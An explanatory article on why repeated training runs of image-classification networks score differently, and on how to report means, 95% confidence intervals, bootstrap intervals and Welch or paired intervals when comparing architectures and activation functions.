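# Means and 95% confidence intervals over repeated training runs when comparing neural-network architectures and activation functions

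## Why the same network scores differently each time it is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". It has thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A training algorithm works through a collection of labelled images in small batches, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the network's error. One pass through the whole collection is called an epoch, and training often takes dozens or hundreds of epochs.

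The people who design networks make many choices before training starts, and two of those choices are the subject here. The architecture is the arrangement of the layers and the connections between them. ResNets, for example, have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, while vision transformers (ViTs) cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. The activation function is the small formula that each unit in a layer applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Without one, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. Four activation functions come up again and again:

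| Function | Formula | Value at x = −1 | at x = 1 | at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | −0.16 | 0.84 | 3.00 |
| Swish | x / (1 + e^(−βx)) | −0.27 | 0.73 | 2.86 |
| Mish | x · tanh(ln(1 + e^x)) | −0.30 | 0.87 | 2.99 |

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In Swish, β is either a constant, usually 1 (as in the values above), or a parameter learned during training. The four curves lie close together over most of their range, so it is unsurprising when swapping one for another changes accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

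Researchers usually judge such a swap by test accuracy, the percentage of images held back from training that the network labels correctly. Most of what follows uses two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 10,000 small test images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers normally measure accuracy on its 50,000 validation images.

Two training runs of the same network design on the same data almost always end at different test accuracies, where a training run is one complete training from the starting point to the scored model. Researchers therefore usually train each arm of a comparison (each competing network, with its full training recipe) several times and report the mean accuracy with a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The gap between two arms is the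 difference between their means, in percentage points.

Any such interval starts from the spread of the runs. For n runs with scores x₁ to xₙ, the mean x̄ is the sum of the scores divided by n, and the standard deviation is

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ].

Runs that score 94.3, 94.5 and 94.7% have a mean of 94.5% and a standard deviation, s, of 0.2 points. This s is an estimate of σ, the true standard deviation over infinitely many runs. In the results below, the number after "±" is s, not a confidence interval, though readers often mistake it for one.

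### What changes from run to run

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list what differs between training runs. The starting weights are random. The training program shuffles the images, usually again for each epoch, so the batches differ. Data augmentation randomly flips, crops or otherwise alters each image to get more variety from a limited collection. Many networks also use dropout, which sets a random part of a layer's values to zero at each step. All these random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, whose entire output is determined by one starting number, the seed. The same seed therefore gives the same starting weights, shuffles and crops.

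The last source of variation is arithmetic, which no seed controls. Computers round after every operation on decimal numbers, so (A + B) + C and A + (B + C) can differ in the final digits. A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of threads at once, and the order in which they add their results to a shared total varies. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes two further sources of variation. Parallel data loading can deliver images out of their planned order. cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network operations, can time several algorithms for the same operation at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which may differ between runs.

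Rounding can change a network's score noticeably even when the seeds, software and hardware are identical. Pham and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10, a popular image classifier, 16 times under such conditions on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes), and the scores ranged from 77.3 to 80.2%. That 2.9-point range was the widest among eleven combinations of library versions; the narrowest was 1.6 points. The test set had only 2,500 images, which inflates the spread; with the usual 10,000, it would probably have been about half as wide. Fixing the seeds reduced the standard deviation only from 0.8 points to 0.7. It reduced the variation substantially only for LeNet, a family of very small digit classifiers, where in one case the range fell from 10.8 points to 0.1. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) similarly reports a fixed-seed standard deviation about 74% as large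 as the one across different seeds. Of the 901 practitioners Pham and colleagues surveyed, 83.8% did not know of such variation or were unsure about it.

Software settings can force deterministic arithmetic, but this slows training. Summers and Dinneen put the loss of speed at around 15% for cuDNN. With those settings and a fixed seed, a run is repeatable, at least on one type of GPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that this repeatability does not extend across GPU types, and that models trained on two different types can reach similar accuracy but make very different individual predictions.

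Fixing the random seed makes a score repeatable but not necessarily representative, because every rerun gives the same draw from the distribution of possible scores. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) used seed 0 throughout their work on better training recipes for ResNet-50. They then trained one recipe with 100 other seeds and got a mean of 79.72% on ImageNet, compared with 79.85% for seed 0. Anyone who reran their code with seed 0 would have reproduced the extra 0.13 points.

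Changing the seed may also vary less of the training than a reader assumes. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on language models that take images as input, the seed controlled the starting weights and dropout but was not passed to the routine that shuffles the data. All three runs in each group therefore used the training examples in the same order. The paper discloses this and calls its standard deviations a lower bound.

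### Why one tiny change is enough

It would be natural to think of the total spread as a sum, with so much from the starting weights and so much from the shuffling. Summers and Dinneen tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 14-layer ResNet, varying one source at a time over 100 runs each:

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 |
| Data order | 0.25 |
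| Augmentation | 0.23 |
| cuDNN arithmetic | 0.22 |
| All of these together | 0.26 |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 |

The combined standard deviation was 0.26, hardly more than any single source produced alone. If the four sources contributed independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) would add up, and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.47.

Training amplifies small differences so strongly that any disturbance leads to nearly the full spread, almost regardless of its source, as the bottom row shows. In one example, Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight in a network by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, a difference on the order of 5 parts in 10 billion, and kept everything else identical. After three epochs, one copy scored 41.27% and the other 30.85%. By the end of training their accuracies were close, at 90.12%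 and 90.0%, but they were different networks. A purely linear model trained the same way showed no such effect.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2024) repeated the experiment at a larger scale and reached the same conclusion, though less clearly for short training runs. In 64-epoch training, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 when everything varied. In 4-epoch training the figures were 0.38 and 0.45, so the sources of variation can add up somewhat in short runs. The "lower bound" in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* is therefore a sensible description for brief training, but probably overcautious for long training.

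In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other randomness from training and disturbed the weights at chosen moments. Changing one weight early in training reliably sent two identical copies of a network toward different solutions, while the same change later did not. Networks already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable. Stability here means that the two copies end up close in their weights and behaviour, not that they score the same on a test set.

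### How large the spread is

The best-known measurement of how scores vary with the seed is *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021). Picard trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, at 30 seconds a run. Accuracy averaged 90.02 ± 0.23% and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. With 500 seeds and a longer schedule, it averaged 90.70 ± 0.20% and ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%. Both accuracy and its spread had levelled off well before the end of the longer runs, so extra epochs would not have removed the spread.

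The range of scores tends to widen as the number of runs increases, because more runs turn up rarer extremes. The 1.82-point range among the 10,000 runs is therefore wider than 50 runs would typically produce. The standard deviation does not tend to grow in this way, so it is better for comparing variation across studies.

Picard lacked the compute to train on ImageNet from scratch, so he fine-tuned three pretrained networks with 50 seeds each. The standard deviations were between 0.08 and 0.11 points, and the ranges were between 0.37 and 0.46 points, which the paper rounds to "about 0.5".

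Picard acknowledged that the CIFAR-10 accuracy was roughly at the 2016 level and that better training might well narrow the spread. Picard also noted that the ImageNet runs started from the same weights in every layer but the last, so they might understate the spread. Jordan later trained a network to 94.42% on CIFAR-10 some 60,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.15 points, smaller than Picard's. On ImageNet, the 100 from-scratch runs by Wightman and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.10 points and a range of 79.50 to 79.98%. Picard's fine-tuned runs had almost exactly the same spread, so sharing the starting weights seems to have reduced it very little.

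Newer architectures also score differently each time they are trained. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three networks, including a ViT and ConvNeXt (a convolutional network from 2022), 50 times each on three small-image datasets. The table shows some of those results alongside the others.

| Source | Network and data | Runs | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
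|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 94.42 | 0.15 |
| Huang | ConvNeXt-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96.61 | 0.13 |
| Huang | ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 93.68 | 0.23 |
| Huang | ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 50 | 70.06 | 0.46 |
| Huang | ConvNeXt-Tiny, Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 67.82 | 0.69 |
| Summers and Dinneen | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20 | 71.9 | 0.10 |
| Jordan | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1,000 | 71.0 | 0.12 |
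| Wightman and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100 | 79.72 | 0.10 |

ImageNet looks calm partly because its validation set is large. When Wightman and colleagues scored the same 100 networks on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set of 10,000 images, the standard deviation rose from 0.10 to 0.23 points. (How far the spread reflects real differences in quality between runs is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

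The spread can be far larger outside these standard benchmarks. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) fine-tuned current vision models to recognise infrastructure in satellite data and scored them by macro-F1, an average of per-class scores between 0 and 1. Over three seeds, the standard deviation ranged from 0.002 for DINOv3 ViT-L/16 to 0.029 for the least consistent model. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a model to find objects from a handful of examples, and on one dataset three seeds scored 6.81, 11.59 and 14.97 on a 100-point scale. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds for certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof shows that small changes cannot alter the network's answer. Three or even ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation,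 but these differences are large enough to show that σ has to be estimated for the task and metric at hand, rather than assumed to match the 0.1 points familiar from ImageNet.

### Gaps of the same size

This variation matters because rival networks often differ by a point or less. For most of CIFAR-10's history as a benchmark, Jordan notes, less than one point separated the top two methods. On ImageNet, according to Picard, the computer-vision community widely considers a half-point difference significant enough to argue for publication at a selective conference. Pham and colleagues cite a published improvement of 0.8 points over WideResNet-28-10, whose identical runs they had seen differ by up to 2.9 points. In a 2026 paper, *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, the variants differed by 0.10 points over three seeds on ImageNet-R, with standard deviations of 0.38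 and 0.12.

Wightman and colleagues' choice of crop ratio, which sets how much of each test image goes into the network, shows how a single seed can affect a decision. With seed 0 under their longest recipe, a ratio of 0.95 scored 80.38% and the customary 0.875 scored 80.14%, and they settled on 0.95. Over ten seeds, the means were 80.24% and 80.18%. The gap had shrunk from 0.24 points to 0.06, and they concluded that 0.95 was not statistically better than 0.875.

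Comparing two networks on one run each can even reverse their ranking. In the fixed-seed experiments of Pham and colleagues, ResNet-56 averaged 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-38 averaged 90.3%, but ResNet-56's worst run scored 90.4% and ResNet-38's best run scored 91.4%. Drawing those two runs would be very unlikely, but smaller chance differences are common. If two networks have the same mean accuracy and their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, one run of each will differ by at least 0.2 points about a third of the time.

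## What a 95% confidence interval over training runs means

Averaging several runs cancels part of this chance variation, and a 95% confidence interval measures how much of it remains. The interval estimates one arm's true mean accuracy, μ, the average over infinitely many training runs of the same recipe, each with a fresh seed.

### From the scores to the interval

Suppose an arm has n independent runs, and each score has variance σ². The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the n scores has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The mean therefore has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the mean of four runs has half the standard deviation of a single score.

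If the scores are normally distributed and σ is known, the interval is x̄ ± 1.96 σ/√n, because a normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. Researchers seldom know σ, so they use the sample standard deviation s instead, which gives the standard error s/√n. But s also varies by chance. With three runs, s is less than half of σ in 22% of experiments, and the interval is then less than half as wide as it would be with σ.

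William Gosset, a brewery statistician who published as "Student", worked out the correction in 1908. The ratio (x̄ − μ) / (s/√n) follows a distribution with heavier tails than the normal, now called Student's t. Its shape depends on n − 1, the degrees of freedom: the n deviations from the mean always add up to zero, so only n − 1 of them can vary freely. The interval becomes

x̄ ± t × s/√n,

where t is the value that the ratio stays within, in either direction, 95% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this formula for scores over seeds. The multiplier t is large for few runs and approaches 1.96 as n grows:

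| Runs (n) | t | Half-width, in units of s | Half-width with 1.96 instead of t | How often the 1.96 interval contains μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 | 1.39 | 70% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 1.13 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 0.88 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 92% |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 94% |

Two runs are nearly useless for this purpose. If s is 0.15 points, the interval extends 1.35 points either side of the mean, far more than the gaps researchers usually argue about. A third run cuts the half-width by 72%, and two more halve what remains. Beyond about ten runs, t hardly changes, so halving the interval takes about four times as many runs.

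Five invented runs that score 94.21, 94.38, 94.47, 94.52 and 94.62% have a mean of 94.44%. The deviations from the mean are −0.23, −0.06, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.18, and their squares add up to 0.0962. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives s = 0.155 points. The standard error is 0.155/√5 = 0.069, and multiplying it by 2.776 gives a half-width of 0.19. The 95% confidence interval runs from 94.25 to 94.63%.

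With very few runs, the width of the interval is partly due to chance. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, the standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.12 over three seeds give half-widths of 0.94 and 0.30 points. This difference does not show that one variant trains more consistently than the other, because two variants with the same true standard deviation would produce sample standard deviations at least this far apart about 18% of the time with three runs each.

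The multiplier 1.96 is correct for a handful of runs only when σ comes from a much larger set of earlier runs. *The FID Lottery* (2026) uses this approach for image generators, which are often scored by FID, a measure of the statistical difference between generated and real images. It estimates from a large panel of trained models that the typical run-to-run standard deviation is 1.3% of the score, so a single model with an FID of about 15 has an interval of ±0.38. The method requires the new configuration's scores to vary as much between runs as the panel's did.

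### What else may follow the "±"

Papers report several different quantities in the same place. The table shows each one for the five invented runs, along with how often a range of that kind contains the true mean if scores are normally distributed.

| What the paper reports | The five runs | Contains μ, 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ± standard error | 94.44 ± 0.07 | 58% | 63% | 66% |
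| Mean ± 1.96 standard errors | 94.44 ± 0.14 | 81% | 88% | 92% |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 94.44 ± 0.16 | 77% | 91% | 99% |
| Minimum to maximum | 94.21 to 94.62 | 75% | 94% | over 99% |
| 95% confidence interval (t) | 94.44 ± 0.19 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The standard deviation and the range describe how much single runs scatter. They don't shrink as runs accumulate, so intervals based on them contain the true mean more and more often. The standard error describes the precision of the mean and shrinks with more runs, but an interval of one standard error on each side of the mean has a low confidence level that changes with n. Motulsky (2014), in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, gives the same 58% for three values, rising to 68% in large samples. Motulsky recommends a confidence interval for showing precision, and the raw values or the standard deviation for showing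 scatter.

Recent papers use all of these conventions. *Sherpa* (2026) reports 68.9 ± 2.0% over three seeds and states that 2.0 is the sample standard deviation. The corresponding 95% interval would be ±5.0 points. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) shades its plots with the population standard deviation over three repetitions, which divides by n instead of n − 1 and is therefore 18% smaller than the sample standard deviation. *Interpretive Efficiency* (2025) uses 1.96 standard errors for its confidence intervals but one standard error for the error bars in its plots. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) also uses 1.96 standard errors, but with 20 runs the real coverage is still about 93.5%.

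In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a table headed "Six-seed CI" gives standard deviations, minima and maxima but no confidence interval. Reading the standard deviation as the interval's half-width happens to make little difference here, because at n = 6 the 95% t interval is the mean ± 1.05 standard deviations.

Readers cannot guess which convention applies, and many do not notice that they would have to. When *Revealing undergraduate biology students’ conception of variability and error bars within graphing* showed students graphs with unlabelled error bars, only a handful of them remarked on the missing label. The same paper cites earlier work in which published researchers confused standard-error bars with confidence intervals. (Conference checklists now ask authors to say which one they used.)

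The best score from several runs tends to overestimate the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the highest exceeds the mean by an average of 0.85σ for three runs, 1.16σ for five and 1.54σ for ten. With σ = 0.15 points, publishing the best of ten runs instead of the mean adds about 0.23 points on average. Little of this gain reflects a better network. Jordan found seeds that scored above 95%, more than half a point over the mean. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

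### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval that contains μ. If a hundred laboratories each trained the same arm five times and calculated a t interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain μ. No laboratory could tell from its own five scores whether its interval was one of them.

The probability that μ lies between 94.25 and 94.63% depends on what was known beforehand as well as on these runs, so it is not necessarily 95%. If 500 earlier runs of the same recipe had averaged 94.10%, the sensible conclusion would be that this interval does not contain μ. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, lists reading the interval as a 95% probability for μ among the common errors, and reports such misunderstandings even in people with advanced statistical training.

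A more practical mistake is to treat the interval as a range for the next run. That requires a prediction interval, which adds the scatter of the new run to the uncertainty of the mean:

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

For the five invented runs this gives 94.44 ± 0.47, or 93.97 to 94.91%, about two and a half times as wide as the confidence interval. This ratio grows with the number of runs. With 500 CIFAR-10 runs, Picard estimated the mean to within 0.02 points, but individual runs spanned more than a point. Someone who plans to train a network once and deploy it needs the wider range.

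If one group computes a 95% confidence interval from five runs of an arm and another group trains the same arm five more times, the second group's mean will fall inside that interval about 88% of the time, not 95%, because the second mean has its own error. Determining whether two arms differ requires an interval for the difference between their means, not an interval for one arm.

### Where the assumptions can fail

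The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that their scores are roughly normal.

Runs are not independent if they share something that varies in the population the author wants to describe. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, reanalysed MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 separately pretrained language models, each fine-tuned with five seeds. The five scores from each pretrained model are related, so Knopov and Shvai kept one fine-tuning seed per model and counted 25 runs rather than 125. Saved copies from different epochs of one training run are not separate runs either. *Teacher-Free Self-Training* used six seeds to select different evaluation problems for one trained model, so even a correct interval over them would leave out the effect of training the model again.

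There is fairly good evidence that scores are normally distributed in standard image classification. Accuracy is an average over thousands of right-or-wrong answers, and such an average is close to normal if the answers are nearly independent. Jordan checked this by simulating each CIFAR-10 test image as an independent flip of a biased coin, using the image's error rate over 60,000 networks. For 64-epoch training, the simulated accuracies had almost the same distribution as the real ones, with a standard deviation of 0.145 points against 0.149. After 4 epochs, the simulated standard deviation was 0.22 points and the real one was 0.56, so errors were clearly not independent there. In Picard's 500 longer runs, the lowest score was 2.8 standard deviations below the mean and the highest was 3.6 above it, roughly what a normal distribution would produce.

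Other training recipes give less consistent results. Knopov and Shvai also analysed 1,000 runs of a small convolutional network that reached only 48.7% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 1.36 points. The distribution had a long lower tail, with the worst run about 8 points, or nearly six standard deviations, below the median. If the results were normally distributed, a run that bad would almost never appear among a thousand. Fine-tuning can also be unstable. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large, a 2018 language model, 1,000 times on one task, accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs.

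Occasional failed runs make the interval least reliable, because a small sample usually contains none of them. Suppose that healthy runs average 94.4% with σ = 0.15, but that one run in twenty collapses and scores ten points lower. The true mean is then 93.9%. Five runs include no collapse 77% of the time, and in those experiments the interval is about ±0.19 around 94.4%, which excludes the true mean. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true mean less than a quarter of the time. With one collapse among the five runs, the interval widens to about ±5.6 points, which includes the true mean but is too wide to be informative.

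*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a case like this in a field where programs learn by trial and error and bad runs are common. About 5% of runs of one standard algorithm scored very low on a simple navigation task, and ten runs missed all of them about 60% of the time. In the paper's example of ten such runs, four kinds of interval, t and bootstrap among them, failed to contain the true mean. A method with almost no assumptions did contain it, but that method is so cautious that it took as many as 1,000 runs to separate two algorithms that the bootstrap could separate with 30. The paper concludes that the only real remedy is more runs. Discarding the extreme scores makes the interval narrower, but it then describes the average of the runs that went well. (What to do with failed runs in a published table is a matter for the later section on reporting.)

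A milder problem appears close to 0 or 100%, where a symmetric interval can include impossible values. Three runs at 99.7, 99.8 and 99.9% give an upper limit of 100.05%. In *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception* (2026), a paper on identifying people by their heartbeat, one t interval for an error rate has a negative lower limit. The paper advises reading that limit as zero. This removes the impossible values, but a negative limit is also a sign that the normal approximation is poor there.

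### The bootstrap with few runs

The bootstrap is the usual alternative when scores may not be normal. A program draws n scores at random from the n observed ones, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It records their mean and repeats this thousands of times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded means are the limits of the interval. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) recommends at least 10,000 repetitions for routine use. More repetitions make the limits more reproducible, but they add no information beyond the n observed scores.

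Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few runs. The bootstrap resamples the observed scores, whose variance around their own mean is Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/n, while the unbiased estimate of σ² divides by n − 1. Its estimate of the variance of the mean is therefore only (n − 1)/n of the unbiased estimate, which is half for two runs, two thirds for three and 80% for five. It also doesn't widen the interval to allow for uncertainty in the sample standard deviation s, as Student's t does. Hesterberg calculates that the two effects together make the interval for five symmetric scores only 63% as wide as the t interval, with actual coverage of about 85%. Coverage is about 90% at ten runs and 93% at twenty. For the five invented runs, the bootstrap gives roughly ±0.12 instead of ±0.19.

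With three runs there are 27 equally likely draws, and one of them contains the lowest score three times. That draw has a probability of 3.7%, which exceeds 2.5%, so the lower limit is the lowest run. By the same argument, the upper limit is the highest run. The "95% interval" is therefore the range from minimum to maximum, which contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

Knopov and Shvai used simulations to measure the shortfall in coverage for the difference in AUROC between two arms. AUROC is the probability that a network ranks a random item of one class above a random item of the other. Their bootstrap resampled both runs and test images. In one setting, with two runs per arm and a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.01, the nominal 95% interval contained the true difference in 83.5% of 1,000 simulated experiments. Coverage rose to 94 or 95% with five to eight runs per arm. When the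 networks' scores for individual images were more strongly correlated, coverage was 72.5% with two runs and only 89.7% with five. Resampling the test images alone, while treating the trained networks as fixed, gave about 53% coverage regardless of the number of runs.

Reinforcement-learning researchers disagree about how many runs are enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that percentile intervals were too narrow with three runs but good with about ten or more. However, it pooled scores over many games, so ten runs per game gave far more than ten scores. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in the field, found that bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often with fewer than about 100 seeds per algorithm-task pair. Neither figure applies directly to image classifiers, whose scores are usually much closer to normally distributed.

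When there are only a few accuracies and no run has obviously failed, the t interval is a better choice than the bootstrap percentile interval. Hesterberg finds it more accurate for samples of up to 34 observations, even from an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) likewise found some formula-based intervals better than the bootstrap in very small samples, though its samples were test cases, not training runs.

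A bootstrap interval over a few runs can still describe those runs. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) trained each version of its object detector with four seeds and calculated the interval from all 256 possible bootstrap draws. The paper warns that four runs cannot reliably show how training varies in general, and it prints the four scores next to each interval.

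## Comparing two networks: the interval for the difference

A comparison of two networks should report the estimated difference between their true means, with a 95% confidence interval for that difference, because readers want to know how far apart the means are. If it gives only a separate interval for each network, readers have to judge the uncertainty of the difference by eye, and the usual way of doing so is wrong.

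### Welch's interval

Suppose arm A has n_A runs with mean x̄_A and standard deviation s_A, and arm B has n_B runs with mean x̄_B and standard deviation s_B. If the runs are independent, the variances of the two means add, so the standard error of the gap is

SE = √( s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B ),

and the interval is (x̄_A − x̄_B) ± t × SE. The multiplier t depends on the degrees of freedom, which Bernard Welch approximated in 1947 by

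ν = ( s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B )² / [ (s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1) ].

The resulting degrees of freedom lie between n − 1 for the network with fewer runs and n_A + n_B − 2, and need not be a whole number. Knopov and Shvai point out that this problem has no exact solution of the standard t form, so the interval's coverage is approximately 95%.

The five invented runs from the previous section had a mean of 94.44% and a standard deviation of 0.155 points. Suppose five runs of a second arm score 94.02, 94.20, 94.25, 94.31 and 94.47%, for a mean of 94.25% and a standard deviation of 0.164 points. The difference in means is 0.19 points, with a standard error of 0.101. With ν = 8.0 degrees of freedom, the critical value t is 2.31. The interval runs from −0.04 to 0.42 points, which includes zero, so we can't tell from these ten runs which arm is better.

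Experiments with more runs give much narrower intervals. Huang trained ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny 50 times each on CIFAR-10. Their mean accuracies were 94.68% and 93.68%, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.23 points. The formula gives ν = 81 and an interval of 1.00 ± 0.08 points.

Student's two-sample interval, an older formula, pools the two standard deviations into one. This changes little when both networks have the same number of runs, but the interval can be much too narrow when the more variable network has fewer. Suppose a baseline has 20 runs with s = 0.13 and a new network has 5 runs with s = 0.23. The half-width is 0.16 points for the pooled interval and 0.28 for Welch's. Because architectures differ in how much they vary from run to run, Welch's interval is the safer default.

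Neither formula works when the comparison is with a single published score, because a standard deviation can't be estimated from one run. If the published network varies as much as the new one, the interval for the difference has the same half-width as the prediction interval. That half-width was 0.47 points for the five invented runs, so a lead of 0.3 points over a published score would be weak evidence that the new network is better.

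Huang also tried to narrow the interval without more training, by using early validation loss to account for part of each arm's run-to-run variation and subtracting that part before calculating the standard error. With 50 runs per arm, the adjustment narrowed eight of nine intervals, by 1.9 to 8.8%. With ten runs per arm, it widened all nine, because estimating the adjustment added more noise than the adjustment removed. It therefore doesn't help with the number of runs feasible for most papers.

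### Overlapping intervals

Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference between the means excludes zero, though many readers take overlap to mean that there is no real difference. Suppose two networks are each trained 25 times, with means of 90.0% and 90.3% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points for both. Each mean has a standard error of 0.1 points, so the intervals are 89.79 to 90.21% and 90.09 to 90.51%, which overlap. The difference of 0.3 points has a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14 points and an interval of 0.02 to 0.58 points, which excludes zero.

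The overlap rule is too strict because it ignores how unlikely it is that both means are far off in opposite directions at once. Two intervals separate only if the difference between the means exceeds the sum of the intervals' half-widths. The interval for the difference excludes zero once the difference exceeds roughly the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths (only roughly, because t also changes). With equal standard errors and many runs, the overlap rule requires a difference 1.41 times as large as necessary. The factor rises to 1.7 with five runs per network and 2.2 with three.

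The overlap rule therefore errs in one direction. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, explains that if two 95% intervals do not overlap, a test of equality would give a p-value below 5%, but that intervals can also overlap when the p-value is below 5%. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were zero.) Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* show how strict the rule is. In one set of 10,000 comparisons, 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, so the rule's error rate was about 0.5%, not 5%. Intervals at the 84% level came closest to a 5% test. Authors could plot those instead, but this depends on the two arms having similar standard errors, and reporting the interval for the gap is simpler.

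### Pairing the runs

Welch's formula treats all the runs as independent. Sometimes each run of A has a natural partner among the runs of B, such as one trained and tested on the same split of the data. The variance of the difference within a pair is

Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where ρ is the correlation between partners' scores. If both arms have the same σ, this simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance to a tenth of its value for independent runs, while a negative correlation increases it. To use the pairing, a researcher subtracts within each pair and applies the one-arm formula to the n differences: d̄ ± t × s_d/√n.

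Pairing reduces the degrees of freedom, because n differences provide only n − 1, whereas two independent arms provide up to 2n − 2. The critical value of t is therefore larger, which makes the interval wider unless the paired results are correlated enough to compensate. The correlation required is about 0.1 with ten pairs, about 0.3 with five, and more than 0.5 with three.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, reports a case where sharing seeds made the interval much narrower. The experiment trained a simulated government's tax policy with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Correlations between runs with the same seed ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, the basic income changed the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by −0.039. The paired interval was −0.052 to −0.027, whereas treating the runs as independent gave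 −0.097 to 0.018. According to Sharma, pairing helped because the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the training settled into, and adding the basic income seldom changed the regime.

A shared seed gives two different architectures much less in common, because their layers have different shapes and the same seed produces unrelated starting weights. If a single random-number generator supplies both the weights and the shuffles, a larger network also draws more numbers from it, which changes the order of the data. Keeping the data order the same would still help little. In Jordan's 64-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, holding data order and augmentation fixed and varying only the starting weights removed only about 2% of the variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.02 between runs that share data order and augmentation. In the 4-epoch runs, the same calculation gives about 0.3.

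In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two agents to find an object in a small grid world, one with memory (an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step) and one without. Both used the same 30 seeds. Their success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, and the paired interval for the 25.1-point gap was 20.8 to 29.5. Independent runs with those standard deviations would have given an interval of almost exactly the same width, so sharing seeds did essentially nothing to narrow it.

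With three seeds, the sample correlation between paired scores is mostly chance. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* reports paired intervals for three variants of one model, and their widths imply sample correlations of 0.81, −0.28 and −0.79. The variant with the −0.79 correlation has a gap of −0.03 points and an interval of −1.79 to 1.72. Welch's formula would have given an interval half as wide, about ±0.85. A researcher should choose between the paired method and Welch's before seeing the results, because picking whichever interval is narrower lowers its coverage.

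Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend pairing whenever possible. They concede that sharing the seed for starting weights does little when the architectures differ, but consider it harmless. That is true of the variance, though not of the degrees of freedom when there are only a few runs. (Their appendix also gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B, which overstates the benefit of pairing. The correct value is √(σ_A² + σ_B²).)

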